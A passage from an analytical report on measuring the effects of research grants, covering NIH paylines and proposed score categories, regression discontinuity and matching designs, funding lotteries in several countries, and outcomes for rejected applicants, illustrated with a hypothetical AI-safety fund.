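At some funders, a better score improves an applicant's chances gradually, with no sudden jump. The true numerator and denominator of the ratio are then both zero, so this design cannot estimate the effect of a grant. Software would still produce a number from chance variation in the data. If chance produced a 5-point jump in funding and a 1-point jump in the safety share, the estimated effect would be 20 points.

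Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, argue that scores inform but do not settle who receives NIH postdoctoral fellowships. They examined applications from 1996 to 2008 and interviewed programme officers at four institutes. After reviewers scored the applications, staff read each one in full, considered the training environment and the institute's priorities, and defended their preferred proposals at a team meeting. The director or a delegate made the final choice. About one in eight applications received a decision out of line with its score, and the share ranged from 7% to 21% across funding rounds. They conclude that neither a sharp nor a fuzzy regression discontinuity design is valid for these fellowships, and they extend the warning to federally funded training programmes that use peer review in general.

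A fuzzy design allows for exceptions, so one out-of-order decision in eight does not rule it out, and the Norwegian boards probably made more. The design does require the chance of funding to jump at some score. A count of out-of-order decisions can't show whether it does, because the exceptions could be spread along the whole list or bunched around a real cutoff. Heggeness and colleagues say their earlier work on NIH research awards showed, in graphs and in the data, that discretion overrode any cutoff. The same kind of evidence would help show whether the chance of receiving a fellowship jumps at a cutoff.

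Their criticism of how Jacob and Lefgren grouped applications is harder to answer. Institutes chose fellows in several rounds a year, but Jacob and Lefgren pooled all of a year's applications to each institute. On the old scale, where 100 was the best score and 500 the worst, a score of 160 might win funding in a round with a cutoff of 170 and be rejected in one with a cutoff of 150. Pooling the two rounds obscures both cutoffs, so decisions that mostly followed the scores within each round look discretionary.

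Heggeness and colleagues instead matched each fellow with unsuccessful applicants who had similar scores and characteristics. In the sample they analysed, 20% of fellows and 12% of unsuccessful applicants later won an R01 or equivalent grant. Matching reduced this gap from 8 percentage points to between 2.6 and 4.6. For NIH research awards in general, the estimated gap after matching was 4.0 to 6.3 points, lower than the estimate in *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, which covers the same years.

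Matching also requires the strong assumption that when staff chose between two applicants with similar scores, their choice was unrelated to the applicants' prospects. Heggeness and colleagues defend this by arguing that the applicants were much alike and that the data include everything staff knew about them. But their interviews indicate that staff had the whole application and the reviewers' written comments, and were trying to pick people who would do well. If staff had any success at this, the matched estimates are too high. The discretion that rules out a fuzzy design therefore probably makes matching less reliable too.

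### The NIH without paylines

According to the NIH, about half of its institutes and centres used to set paylines (score cutoffs for funding), but they sometimes skipped applications inside the line and funded others outside it. The NIH (2025) ended the use of paylines with its Unified Funding Strategy. Since the January 2026 round of advisory council reviews, which follow the expert panels' reviews, institutes "must not rely on" a score cutoff when they plan their awards. They have to weigh scientific merit together with their own priorities, researchers' career stage, geographic balance and the available budget. The NIH's main reason is that a payline uses only the overall score and can ignore everything else the reviewers wrote.

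This changed little for some institutes. In Adams, Aklin and colleagues, *NIH Institute and Center Director Perspectives*, the child health institute's acting director writes that it had already moved away from paylines, and her counterpart at the dental institute writes that it has long based decisions on several factors. The neurology institute, by contrast, is giving up a payline-based strategy. The directors promise to document internally each decision to fund an application but make no such promise about rejections, so an evaluator may find no record of why an institute passed over a better-scored proposal.

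In August 2026 the agency went further, with NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). Panels would still score applications and the NIH would still average the scores, but it would report only a category:

| Category | Basis |
|---|---|
| Most competitive | Top 25% of overall scores |
| Competitive | 26% to 50% |
| Not discussed | The rest |

Applicants, their universities, programme staff, institute leaders and the advisory councils would no longer see the overall score or the percentile.

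The NIH argues that scores distinguish imperfectly between applications and that written reviews contain information a single number loses. It expects staff to use their own expertise more when they don't have the number, and it notes that other federal funders, including the National Science Foundation, already work similarly. *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes* (2026) adds that officials made the categories large to avoid "creating artificial pay lines". At an NIH webinar on the wider strategy, Jon Lorsch, the deputy director for extramural research, said that the strategy makes peer review more important.

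Several scientific bodies disagreed. The American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS, 2026) opposed ending score reporting. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) warned that peer review would become more of an eligibility screen, and that outsiders would find it harder to tell when an award departs from the reviewers' judgement. Evaluators would have the same difficulty estimating the denominator of the fuzzy ratio, which measures how closely awards follow scores.

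The comment period closed on 13 October 2026. In early November, the pseudonymous grant reviewer DrugMonkey (2026) still described the change as a proposal in *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*. The Open Research Funders Group's *ORFG Responds to NIH RFI on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) also called it a proposal.

### What is left for future studies

Researchers can still use decisions made before 2026 at the NIH institutes that had paylines. Grants from the early 2020s are only now old enough for a five-year count of publications, so good studies of the discontinued payline system could keep appearing for some years.

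For decisions since January 2026, an evaluator should expect the chance of funding to rise gradually with score, without a jump. DrugMonkey served on a panel whose applications were up for funding in 2026, and later looked up which ones had won. Few had, and he recalled that some of the winners could not have scored especially well. That is what one would expect without a cutoff, though it is one reviewer's memory of one panel, and he never saw the final scores.

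Many NIH applications now have no overall score. Under the agency's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), most panels preparing for the January 2027 round discuss only 30% to 35% of applications, and only those get an overall score. Institutes will also consider the middle third, which panels label competitive without discussing, so some grantees will have no score to use as the running variable. The NIH made similar changes for the 2026 rounds to cope with a backlog.

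The August proposal could give researchers a cutoff again. Staff would receive an application at the 24th percentile labeled "most competitive" and one at the 26th labeled "competitive", although the panel had ranked them almost equally. Staff would not be able to see how close either was to the boundary. If the label influenced their decisions, the chance of funding would jump at that boundary.

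The jump might be large. DrugMonkey puts the NIH's recent success rate at about 13%. If four-fifths of the awards went to the top category and the rest to the second, and the score made no difference within each category, about 42% of "most competitive" applications would be funded, against 10% of "competitive" ones. That jump of over 30 percentage points is larger than the one in Norway. The true figure would probably be smaller, because staff would still read the critiques, and an application that barely made the top category would tend to have less favorable ones.

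None of this is possible unless the NIH keeps the scores and lets researchers use them. With only the categories, an evaluator would have to compare one quarter of the applications with the next, even though the panel's favourite has little in common with a proposal at the 50th percentile. The August notice doesn't mention storing the scores or giving researchers access to them. The NIH hadn't consistently saved the weaker scores in the fellowship data that Heggeness and colleagues used, so they had to drop every application beyond the 60th percentile. Marcum (2026), in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, asked the agency to instead publish full scores for both funded and unfunded applications.

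Even with the scores, the exclusion restriction would be doubtful. Marcum points out that universities use review results to decide who gets bridge funding and protected research time. If they began relying on the label, an unfunded researcher at the 24th percentile might get help that one at the 26th did not. The comparison would still measure the combined effect of the label and the better chance of a grant, but dividing that effect by the funding jump would attribute all of it to the grant.

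Reviewers might also learn to aim their scores at the boundary. DrugMonkey says that nearly all of them already shade their scores towards the outcome they want. This is probably a smaller problem than the label, because the panel's scores are averaged and the boundary depends on how other applications do, so no single reviewer could place a proposal just inside the top quarter with much precision. A density test could check for it.

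The result would apply to applicants around the 25th percentile. When an institute funded roughly in score order, the marginal grantee had a much better score than these applicants, so the new estimates wouldn't be directly comparable with Jacob and Lefgren's. The boundary at 50% would be little use, because applications that a panel doesn't discuss have no final score.

Staff may also rebuild a ranking. Under the proposal, they would still have the assigned reviewers' scores on individual criteria, and Marcum expects that some would create undocumented "shadow rankings" from the written critiques. If an institute averaged the criterion scores and applied a cutoff, an evaluator could in principle infer that cutoff from the awards, as Adda and colleagues did in Norway, with the same risk of misplacing it.

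The NIH's point that scores are imperfect at telling applications apart also supports a random draw within the top category. Under the proposal, staff would choose among similar applicants by judgement, which would reintroduce selection bias. With a draw, the applicants who were not picked would form a proper comparison group.

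## Funding lotteries as experiments

A funding lottery selects winners by random draw, so no programme officer's hunch affects the final choice. Funders usually call this method *partial randomisation* because reviewers still reject many applications before the draw. Which applicants enter the draw mostly determines what an evaluator can learn from it.

### Who enters the draw

Under the simplest rule, every application that reviewers judge good enough to fund has the same chance of winning. If the invented fund set this quality bar at a score of 50, then 70 of its 100 applicants would enter a draw for 30 grants. The difference in average outcomes between winners and losers would estimate the average effect of a grant on all fundable applicants, from the barely acceptable to the best.

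Some funders follow their ranking and use chance only to break ties at the funding line. Suppose reviewers at the invented fund can't separate the seven applicants who scored between 68 and 71. The fund pays the 27 people above them and draws three winners from the seven. The estimate then describes applicants at the funding line, who are almost the same people as in a regression discontinuity design with a cutoff of 70. The evaluator no longer has to adjust for the relationship between scores and outcomes, but has only seven applicants to compare.

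Under another rule, the funder supports outstanding proposals without a draw. CoARA's *Assessment lotteries*, guidance from a coalition that wants to reform research assessment, describes a version in which a funder pays for all the "musts" and draws among the "shoulds". The invented fund might pay the 15 applicants who scored 80 or more and draw another 15 from the 35 who scored between 60 and 79. The estimated effect would then cover only this middle group, not the applicants whom reviewers rated highest.

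| Rule at the invented fund | Funded without a draw | In the draw | Grants drawn | Whom the estimate describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality bar at 50 | 0 | 70 | 30 | All fundable applicants |
| Tie-break among scores of 68–71 | 27 | 7 | 3 | Applicants at the funding line |
| Scores of 80 or more bypass the draw | 15 | 35 | 15 | Good but not outstanding applicants |

A funder can also hold the draw before anyone writes a proposal, so that, as CoARA points out, the losers spend no time on an application. *Adding lottery to funding process 'improves women's success rates'* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reports on a German programme that tried this. Researchers found that the approach could raise women's chance of success by almost a quarter.

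A lottery for the right to apply is a fuzzy design, because winning doesn't guarantee a grant. If reviewers fund 30% of the winners, the evaluator must divide the difference in outcomes between winners and losers by 0.3, which more than triples the random error. The resulting estimate applies to people whom reviewers would fund if they could apply. It is valid only if writing a proposal has no effect on outcomes by itself, which is doubtful if planning a safety project gets people interested in doing one.

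### Comparing winners with losers

Within a single draw, the estimated effect is the winners' average outcome minus the losers' average outcome, with no bandwidth to choose and no line to fit. The counting test for a narrow window around a cutoff also works here, and it doesn't require the assumption that scores are as good as random, because the funder chose the winners at random.

Most funders hold a draw every year, with different odds each time, and simply pooling the results can give a badly wrong estimate of the grant's effect. Suppose the invented fund holds two yearly draws with 40 applicants each. It can afford 10 grants in the first year and 30 in the second, when the applicants are more committed to safety because the subject has become popular. Receiving a grant raises any applicant's safety share by exactly 4 points.

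| Draw | Winners | Winners' safety share | Losers | Losers' safety share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 | 44% | 30 | 40% | 4 points |
| Second year | 30 | 64% | 10 | 60% | 4 points |
| Both years pooled | 40 | 59% | 40 | 45% | 14 points |

Both draws were fair, but pooling them reintroduces selection bias. Three-quarters of the winners come from the second year, when everybody did more safety work, and three-quarters of the losers come from the first. As a result, the pooled gap between winners and losers is more than three times the true effect.

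One remedy is to calculate the gap within each draw and then average the gaps. Another is to weight each winner by 1/p and each loser by 1/(1 − p), where p is the chance of winning in that person's draw. A first-year winner, who had a 25% chance, counts four times, and a second-year winner counts one and a third times. The weighted averages are 54% for winners and 50% for losers, which gives the correct effect of 4 percentage points.

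Evaluators often use a regression instead, with a separate starting level for each draw:

Yᵢ = a_d + τWᵢ + errorᵢ

Here a_d is the average outcome without a grant in draw d, and Wᵢ is 1 for a winner and 0 for a loser. The regression also gives 4 points. If the effect differs between draws, the regression weights each draw by n × p × (1 − p), where n is the number of people in the draw and p is the share who win. A draw in which 20 of 40 people win gets a weight of 10, while one in which 4 of 40 win gets 3.6. The estimate is closer to the effect in the evenly split draws than to the average effect across all participants. A draw that everybody wins gets no weight because it has no losers to compare with the winners.

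Some winners will decline the money, perhaps because they have taken a job elsewhere. The evaluator should still compare everyone who won with everyone who lost, then divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in the share funded. Dropping the winners who declined would make the two groups differ, because the losers include people who would also have declined and nobody can identify them. If 90% of winners accept a grant, no loser gets one and the gap in safety share is 3.6 points, the estimated effect is 3.6 ÷ 0.9 = 4 points. As in a fuzzy design, this is the effect on people whose funding depended on the draw. When a declined grant goes to someone further down the random list, it is safest to count that person as a loser who got funded.

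Losers who reapply and win need the same treatment. If 20% of losers later get a grant, the difference in the share funded falls to 0.7 and the gap in outcomes shrinks too. Dividing the gap in outcomes by the difference in the share funded corrects for this only roughly. A grant that arrives two years late has less time to affect publications, so the corrected estimate tends to be too high. Excluding losers who later win would be worse, because it would remove the most persistent losers and keep equally persistent winners. The Chilean study of FONDECYT grants excluded applicants in this way. For applicants who enter several draws, it is simplest to use the result of the first.

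### The New Zealand trial

New Zealand's Health Research Council was the first major government funder to allocate research grants by lottery. It began in 2013 with its Explorer Grants, which pay for early work on ideas that could transform a field of health research. According to *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020), each grant is worth NZ$150,000 (about US$100,000) for up to two years, and the scheme takes up 2% of the council's annual spending.

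Applicants send a six-page proposal without their names. Three panel members each judge whether the idea is potentially transformative and viable, and the proposal enters the pool if at least two say yes. Staff then use a spreadsheet to give every proposal in the pool a random number and fund them from the lowest number up until the money runs out.

The odds varied greatly from year to year:

| Year | Applications | In the pool | Funded | Share of pool funded |
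|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 116 | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 2014 | 24 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 2015 | 45 | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| 2016 | 38 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 2017 | 34 | 13 | 11 | 85% |
| 2018 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2019 | 77 | 24 | 15 | 63% |

In 2016 and 2018 the budget covered everyone in the pool, so those rounds have no losers and can't contribute to a comparison within draws, which leaves 67 of the 86 pooled applications. The 2017 round had only two losers. Under the regression weights above, the five remaining draws carry about as much information as a single even draw among 51 people. Pooling the rounds without weights would be a mistake, since nearly half of the losers come from 2013 but only 3 of the 56 winners do.

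In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) used the lottery as a randomised trial. They followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years and compared winners with losers. They report rate ratios, which divide the winners' rate of publication or citation by the losers' rate, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Rate ratio | 95% credible interval |
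|---|---|---|
| Publications | 0.95 | 0.67 to 1.39 |
| Citations | 1.06 | 0.79 to 1.43 |

(A credible interval is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. Given the statistical model and its starting assumptions, the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying inside it.)

Winners published about 5% less than losers and were cited about 6% more, but both intervals are wide. The interval for publications runs from a one-third decrease to a 39% increase, which includes the 7% increase that Jacob and Lefgren estimated for standard NIH grants and the 20% increase for NIH fellowships. The trial makes a very large effect on publications unlikely, but it can't distinguish a grant with no effect on publications from one that increases them as much as an NIH fellowship.

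Barnett and colleagues conclude that funding had no clear impact on research outputs, which does not show that it had none. In an announcement from HERC, the health economics research centre at Oxford, their co-author Philip Clarke calls the results "inconclusive" and describes the study as an important proof of concept. Both descriptions seem right. With 88 people, the trial was too small to detect a modest effect, but it showed that a funder can run a lottery for years and that researchers can follow up the losers.

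A larger trial with the same outcomes would still leave some questions unanswered. Explorer Grants last up to two years and papers take time to appear, so an average follow-up of 3.8 years probably misses some of the work. The scheme also funds risky projects, and if one in fifty transforms a field while the rest achieve little, an average over a few dozen winners could easily miss the benefit. These counts also don't measure whether research changed direction, even though the scheme exists to get people to try something new.

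The council tells the losers that their proposal was "fundable but not funded", which might help them persuade another funder. Winners and losers both had the panel's approval, so the trial measured what the award added to that approval. In a regression discontinuity study, narrowly rejected applicants usually have no such endorsement, so the two kinds of estimate are not quite comparable even for similar grants.

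### Lotteries in Britain, Austria, Germany and Switzerland

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, could provide a much larger trial. Since 2022 it has awarded its Small Research Grants by lottery among the applications that its Fellows judge good enough. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the latest round received over 1,100 applications and that around 60% usually pass. One round therefore puts more than 600 applications into the draw, compared with 86 in seven years in New Zealand.

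The results published so far cover who applies and who wins. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage submitted 13% of applications and won 11% of awards before the change, and 19% and 17% after it. A fair draw gives every applicant in it the same chance, so the remaining gap between their shares of applications and awards must come from the quality check or from luck.

Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change …?*, used the Academy's postdoctoral and mid-career fellowships as a comparison and found that the switch brought in about 500 more applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. Any later estimate of what the grants achieve will therefore describe the people a lottery attracts, who may differ from those who applied under the old system.

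Nobody yet knows how the Academy's grants affected later research. When the Academy extended the trial to 2028, its vice-president Margot Finn explained that three years had been too short because the grants last up to two years. Barnett and Clarke are analysing the data, and according to HERC they intend to return to the question that the New Zealand trial left unresolved.

The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) awards some grants in its 1000 Ideas programme by lottery but funds the best proposals directly. The programme gives grants of up to about €175,000 for risky basic research, and from 2020 to 2025 it funded 107 of 1,135 applications. Members of the fund's board screen anonymous proposals, and an international jury discusses the most promising. The jury recommends some for immediate funding and puts others in a pool marked "worthy of funding". The board then draws a similar number of winners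 from the pool, using sealed letters. Successful applicants never learn whether they were recommended by the jury or drawn from the pool.

The consultancy Technopolis evaluated the programme in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026), comparing how the publications of funded and unfunded applicants changed after the decision. It found no clear effect on citations within science, but funded researchers' work became more interdisciplinary. Their work's score on an interdisciplinarity index, which averaged 0.54, rose by 0.027 more than that of unfunded applicants' work, with a standard error of 0.013.

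The comparison doesn't use the lottery, so the evidence is too weak to call this a causal effect of the funding, as Vingre and colleagues do. The funded group includes the jury's favourites, and the unfunded group includes everyone the board screened out. The method subtracts earlier gaps between the groups, like the calculation that gave 5 points for the invented fund, and has the same weakness. The jury was looking for unconventional ideas, so it may well have chosen people who were about to combine fields anyway. The two groups had followed similar trends before they applied, but that doesn't rule this out.

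Comparing draw winners with draw losers would avoid this problem. The evaluators had the information to do this, but they used the draw only to study selection, and they warn that few applications reached it. Oddly, among proposals in the lottery, applicants with a citation record one standard deviation above average were about 16 percentage points less likely to win, while those whose past work was more interdisciplinary than average by the same margin were about 10 points more likely to win. Summarizing the evaluation in *Funding high-risk research*, Vingre takes this as evidence that the lottery changes what gets funded.

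A lottery can weaken the link between an applicant's record and their chance of a grant, because it replaces a judgement that may have favoured well-cited people. But a random draw doesn't depend on citations, so it can't systematically select poorly cited people. If the winners had fewer earlier citations than the losers, either this happened by chance in a small pool or the sample mixes groups with different chances of winning. An evaluator should treat the difference as a failed balance check and adjust for earlier citations and interdisciplinarity before comparing the winners' later work with the losers'.

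The Austrian rules would also complicate that comparison. Applicants who lose the draw may resubmit the same idea to the next call, but other rejected applicants may not. Since 2022, those who lose the draw have also been the only applicants to receive feedback. Among those who resubmitted, 17% changed nothing and another 24% made only superficial changes. Some of the losers will therefore have received the same grant about a year later.

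In the evaluators' survey, 56% of awardees said their project would not have happened without the programme, but only 37% of unfunded applicants said they would not pursue their idea further. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, but the difference gives some reason to suspect that awardees overestimate the grant's effect, as winners did in the Nigerian business plan competition. FWF responded to the evaluation by promising to continue the programme, budget permitting, with "the possibility of partial randomization".

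The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany designed its lottery to compare jury selection with random selection. *The experimental research funder's handbook*, by Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues, describes how the lottery worked in Experiment!, a scheme that offered up to €120,000 for risky ideas. Each year from 2017, a jury identified between 45 and 85 sound proposals and picked 15 to 20 of them for funding. Staff then put a numbered ball for every sound proposal, including the jury's picks, into a toy bingo drum and drew as many winners as the jury had chosen. If a proposal won both ways, staff did not draw a replacement.

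With this design, the foundation can test whether a jury picks better projects than chance does. To measure the effect of a grant, it would also have to follow the sound proposals that neither the jury nor the lottery selected. The foundation's evaluators surveyed only grant recipients. According to Bendiscioli and colleagues, the large number of applicants (5,051 over the life of the scheme) and European data protection law prevented the evaluators from including unsuccessful applicants.

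The Swiss National Science Foundation uses chance only to break ties between applications near the funding line that its panels can't separate. Each round would add only a few people to a study, so an evaluator would have to combine many rounds and weight each by its odds of winning. According to a summary of case studies by EMBO, the European life sciences organisation, applicants, reviewers, the public and the media have accepted the Swiss, German, Austrian and New Zealand lotteries well, but funders need more evidence on whether lotteries improve diversity or save effort. The New Zealand trial appears to be the only published comparison of what winners and losers of a funding lottery did afterwards.

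### Objections to lotteries

Many researchers fear that a lottery will fund weaker work. In Austria, 46% of awardees and 51% of unfunded applicants associated the draw with a higher risk of selecting low-quality projects. Among grantees of the Volkswagen Foundation's scheme, 56% shared the concern.

The usual defence of a funding lottery is that reviewers have already removed the weak proposals and can't reliably rank the rest. Liu and colleagues cite research in which reviewers of the same application often disagreed, and in which the scores of funded projects poorly predicted how much they produced. This is a good argument for a draw among near-ties, but it is less convincing for a pool that includes 60% of all applicants, as the British Academy's does, because reviewers could probably tell the best of those from the worst. A funder can test this by having reviewers score everyone in the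 pool before the draw. If high-scoring winners do no better work than low-scoring winners, ranking them would have added little.

Others object that a draw gives an exceptional proposal the same chance as one that barely passed. One New Zealand applicant asked why the council didn't just use the rank. Ten others, commenting on whether lotteries should spread to other grants, suggested funding the stand-out applications and drawing among the rest. This answers the objection, but an evaluator then has fewer people to compare and learns nothing about the effect of funding the strongest applicants.

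Some people in the Austrian survey also objected to lotteries on principle, because they thought a lottery was incompatible with scientific excellence and the responsible use of public money, or that it disregarded the effort of writing a proposal. New Zealand applicants reported a median of ten days' work on their proposals. Defenders answer that luck already plays a large part in who gets funded. Researchers interviewed in Austria told the evaluators that conventional review contains what Vingre calls "hidden randomness", including differences between reviewers and the dynamics of a panel. The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026), an opinion piece in a neuroscience magazine, argues that luck has always affected which proposals above a quality threshold get funded.

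That reply shows that a lottery need not be less fair than the current system, but it can still be unfair, because bias can affect who gets into the pool. Lotteries also save applicants less time than their supporters hoped. In New Zealand, 75% of those surveyed said the draw made no difference to how long they spent on their application, probably because they still had to convince a panel first.

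Applicants' opinions of lotteries depend partly on whether they were funded. Liu and colleagues found that 63% of respondents accepted a lottery for Explorer Grants and 25% did not, but only 39% of those invited replied. Among applicants from 2013 to 2018, 78% of the winners who answered approved, compared with 44% of those the panel had rejected. The 2019 applicants answered before they knew their results, and the published totals imply that 74% of them approved. This is probably the best single figure, because the results could not have influenced their answers. For Austria's 1000 Ideas programme, 81% of awardees and 57% of unfunded applicants found a lottery acceptable.

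Almost half of the Volkswagen Foundation's grantees thought that partial randomisation could harm a recipient's reputation. The German and Austrian funders address this by not telling winners whether a jury or a draw chose them. An evaluator can still use the draws if the funder keeps a private record of who was in each one. The secrecy also helps the evaluation, because winners can't dismiss their success as luck and change their plans as a result.

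Support is weaker for other kinds of grant. When Liu and colleagues asked about using a lottery beyond Explorer Grants, 40% were in favour and 37% against. Austrian respondents were especially doubtful about using lotteries for larger awards, which they thought required expert judgement and a track record. Funders will therefore find it easiest to introduce lotteries for small grants. These probably change a researcher's career less, so evaluating them requires larger studies.

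## What happens to applicants who are turned down

Lottery losers and narrowly rejected applicants show an evaluator what happens after a rejection, which is not the same as what happens without funding. Some find another funder, some improve their proposal and reapply, and others give up the project or leave research altogether. The estimated effect of a grant depends on how many do each.

In a new example using the invented fund, applicants near its cutoff write six safety papers in five years if they get a grant, and four if they carry on with no outside money.

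| What just-rejected applicants do | Their average | Measured effect of a grant |
|---|---|---|
| All carry on without money | 4.0 papers | 2.0 papers |
| 40% find equally good funding elsewhere and write six | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 10% leave research and write none | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 40% win a grant on a later attempt and write five | 4.4 | 1.6 |

Grantees write six papers in every row, so the estimates differ only because the rejected applicants behave differently. Each estimate correctly measures the effect of getting a grant instead of a rejection, but a funder could easily misread it as the effect of the money alone.

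The third row is the easiest to misread. Suppose the 10% left because the rejection convinced them that they had no future in safety research. Without the fund, they would still be writing papers, so part of the 2.4-paper effect is harm done by the rejection. One way to look for such harm is to add a comparison group of people who never applied. *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) used such a group, comparing grant recipients and rejected applicants with similar researchers outside the competition. But people who choose not to apply probably have different plans from applicants, so this brings back some selection bias.

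Applying can also benefit people. *The Value of Research Funding for Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (2020), a study of Swiss grants, notes that even unsuccessful applicants learn from writing a proposal. Winners and losers both get that benefit, so comparing them doesn't measure it. If a safety fund's call for proposals prompted a hundred people to plan their first safety project, it might change the field in a way that neither design would detect.

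### When rejected applicants find other money

If a share q of just-rejected applicants find equivalent funding, the measured effect is

(1 − q) × the effect of having money rather than none

In the second row of the table, this is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 papers. An evaluator who knows q can divide 1.2 by 0.6 to recover the 2 papers, much as in a fuzzy design. This requires a record of every applicant's other funding and assumes that a year of support is worth the same from any funder.

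The lower figure, 1.2 papers per grant, can understate what a fund's grants add to the field. Suppose the 40% of these people who would have found money anyway would have got it from a second safety fund with a fixed budget. When the first fund supports them, the second can spend that money on other people. If each of those people also gains two papers, the field gains 1.2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2 papers per grant. Because of this displacement, the lower figure leaves out part of a grant's benefit when other safety funders have good applicants waiting. It is closer to the truth when they have more money than good applicants.

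Rejected applicants who find other funding may also change topics. A narrowly rejected applicant who takes a job making models faster might publish as many papers as a grantee, but none on safety. The grant would then have no effect on the total number of papers, but it would still increase the number about safety.

Jacob and Lefgren suggested that displacement explained why large NIH grants added so few papers. Whether rejected applicants catch up seems to vary a good deal between funding systems.

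### Dutch applicants who stopped applying

In the Netherlands, rejected applicants fell further behind the winners. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied the Veni, a €250,000 grant for recent PhD graduates. The Matthew effect is the tendency of early success to bring more success, regardless of ability. Every winner had a higher score than every rejected applicant, so the design was sharp. The researchers compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked rejected applicants.

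| Outcome | Just-rejected | Just-funded |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, applicants who narrowly won a Veni grant received more than twice as much money from four later Dutch and European competitions as those who narrowly missed one. The gap, not counting the Veni itself, was about €40,000 after four years and €180,000 after eight. Applicants in neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the list showed no such difference, so the gap at the cutoff is unlikely to reflect ability.

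Part of the gap arose because just-rejected applicants entered fewer competitions, although Bol and colleagues found that they were no more likely to have left academia or moved abroad. Suppose they had applied as often as just-funded applicants. If the additional applicants had won as often as the just-rejected people who did apply (10 in 40), the 19-point difference in application rates would account for about 5 points of the 16-point gap in winning. If they had won as often as the just-funded people who applied (26 in 59), it would account for about 8 points. The rest could be because reviewers favoured people with a prize on their CV, or because winners had more time to prepare a strong proposal.

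The extra money had no visible effect on publications, citations or the h-index (a combined measure of the two), none of which jumped at the cutoff. Applicants who were narrowly rejected may have had support that the data don't cover, such as a university salary, or a grant of this size may add little to what a junior researcher publishes.

These results make any long follow-up harder to interpret. Eight years after the decision, the two groups differ by one Veni and by €180,000 of later funding, so the difference in professorships reflects the combined effect of the Veni and the later funding. If a safety fund found its early grantees still in the field after eight years, that might likewise reflect later grants that the first one helped them win.

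### NIH applicants who left and those who stayed

Rejection drove some applicants out of the NIH system. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, examined R01 applications from 1990 to 2005 by researchers who had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years. They inferred a cutoff for each review panel and year from the third-worst score that won funding. They then compared 561 funded applicants with 623 rejected ones, all within five points of the cutoff on a scale of several hundred. The two groups were similar on all ten characteristics they checked, and a density test showed no bunching of scores at the cutoff.

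In a fuzzy regression discontinuity design, a narrow rejection raised an applicant's chance of permanently leaving the NIH system within ten years by an estimated 12.6%. Leaving the system means neither applying for NIH grants nor holding one, so some of these people may have continued with other funding.

The rejected applicants who remained had largely caught up in funding. An R01 was worth $1.3 million on average over five years, yet the just-rejected group received only about $0.3 million less from the NIH in that time, and the difference disappeared in the next five years. Many of them had presumably won another NIH grant soon after being rejected. This displacement within a single funder would shrink the measured effect of an R01 even if no other source of money existed. Wang and colleagues found no sign that rejected applicants had made up the difference with money from the National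 Science Foundation.

Among applicants who stayed in the NIH system, the just-rejected and just-funded groups published about the same number of papers. Surprisingly, 16.1% of the just-rejected group's papers over the next five years were hits, meaning in the top 5% by citations for their field and year, against 13.3% for the just-funded group. By the fuzzy estimate, a narrow rejection raised the chance of a hit by 6.1 percentage points over ten years. Wang and colleagues concluded that early failure seems to improve the work of those who persevere.

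The researchers tested several explanations. Just-rejected applicants didn't turn to more novel work or more distinguished co-authors, and they changed institution about as often as the others. Rejection also had little effect on research direction, measured by the overlap in subject keywords between each later paper and the author's earlier papers (the number of shared keywords divided by the number of distinct keywords in the two sets combined). This last result is limited evidence for a safety funder, because R01 applicants usually ask for money to continue in a field they already work in.

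The obvious alternative explanation is *screening*, in which rejection drives out weaker researchers, so the remaining ones look better even though nobody has improved. Wang and colleagues found that the people who stayed in each group had looked alike before the decision. They also removed the just-funded researchers with the worst hit records until the same share of each group remained, and the just-rejected group still did better. This procedure, which they call conservative removal, is a demanding test if rejection only ever pushes people out. The main point of dispute with the later replication is whether that assumption holds.

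Even if the improvement is real, it may not make up for the researchers who left. Just-rejected researchers who stayed published about 19% more hits each than just-funded ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. If 70% of just-funded applicants and 58% of just-rejected ones stayed, and those who left wrote no hits, the two groups would have almost the same number of hits per original applicant.

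### A replication at six funders

Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, tested both findings on 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders: Austria's FWF, Luxembourg's national research fund, Britain's Wellcome Trust and three Canadian bodies. The six funders shared their data through a common platform.

Most of these programmes had no hard cutoff. For each call, the researchers estimated how the chance of funding rose with the review score and used that estimate to set a threshold. They then took the five funded and five unfunded applications closest to the threshold. This left 1,699 applications, under 2% of the total.

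Traag and colleagues describe their method as akin to a fuzzy regression discontinuity design. But they compared funded with unfunded applicants, rather than everyone above the threshold with everyone below it, so panels' exceptions to the threshold can bring back some selection bias. They acknowledge this problem and report that the two groups were nearly identical in age, career stage and earlier publications. Five applications on each side of the threshold can also be a wide window, since it would cover half the list in a call with 20 applicants.

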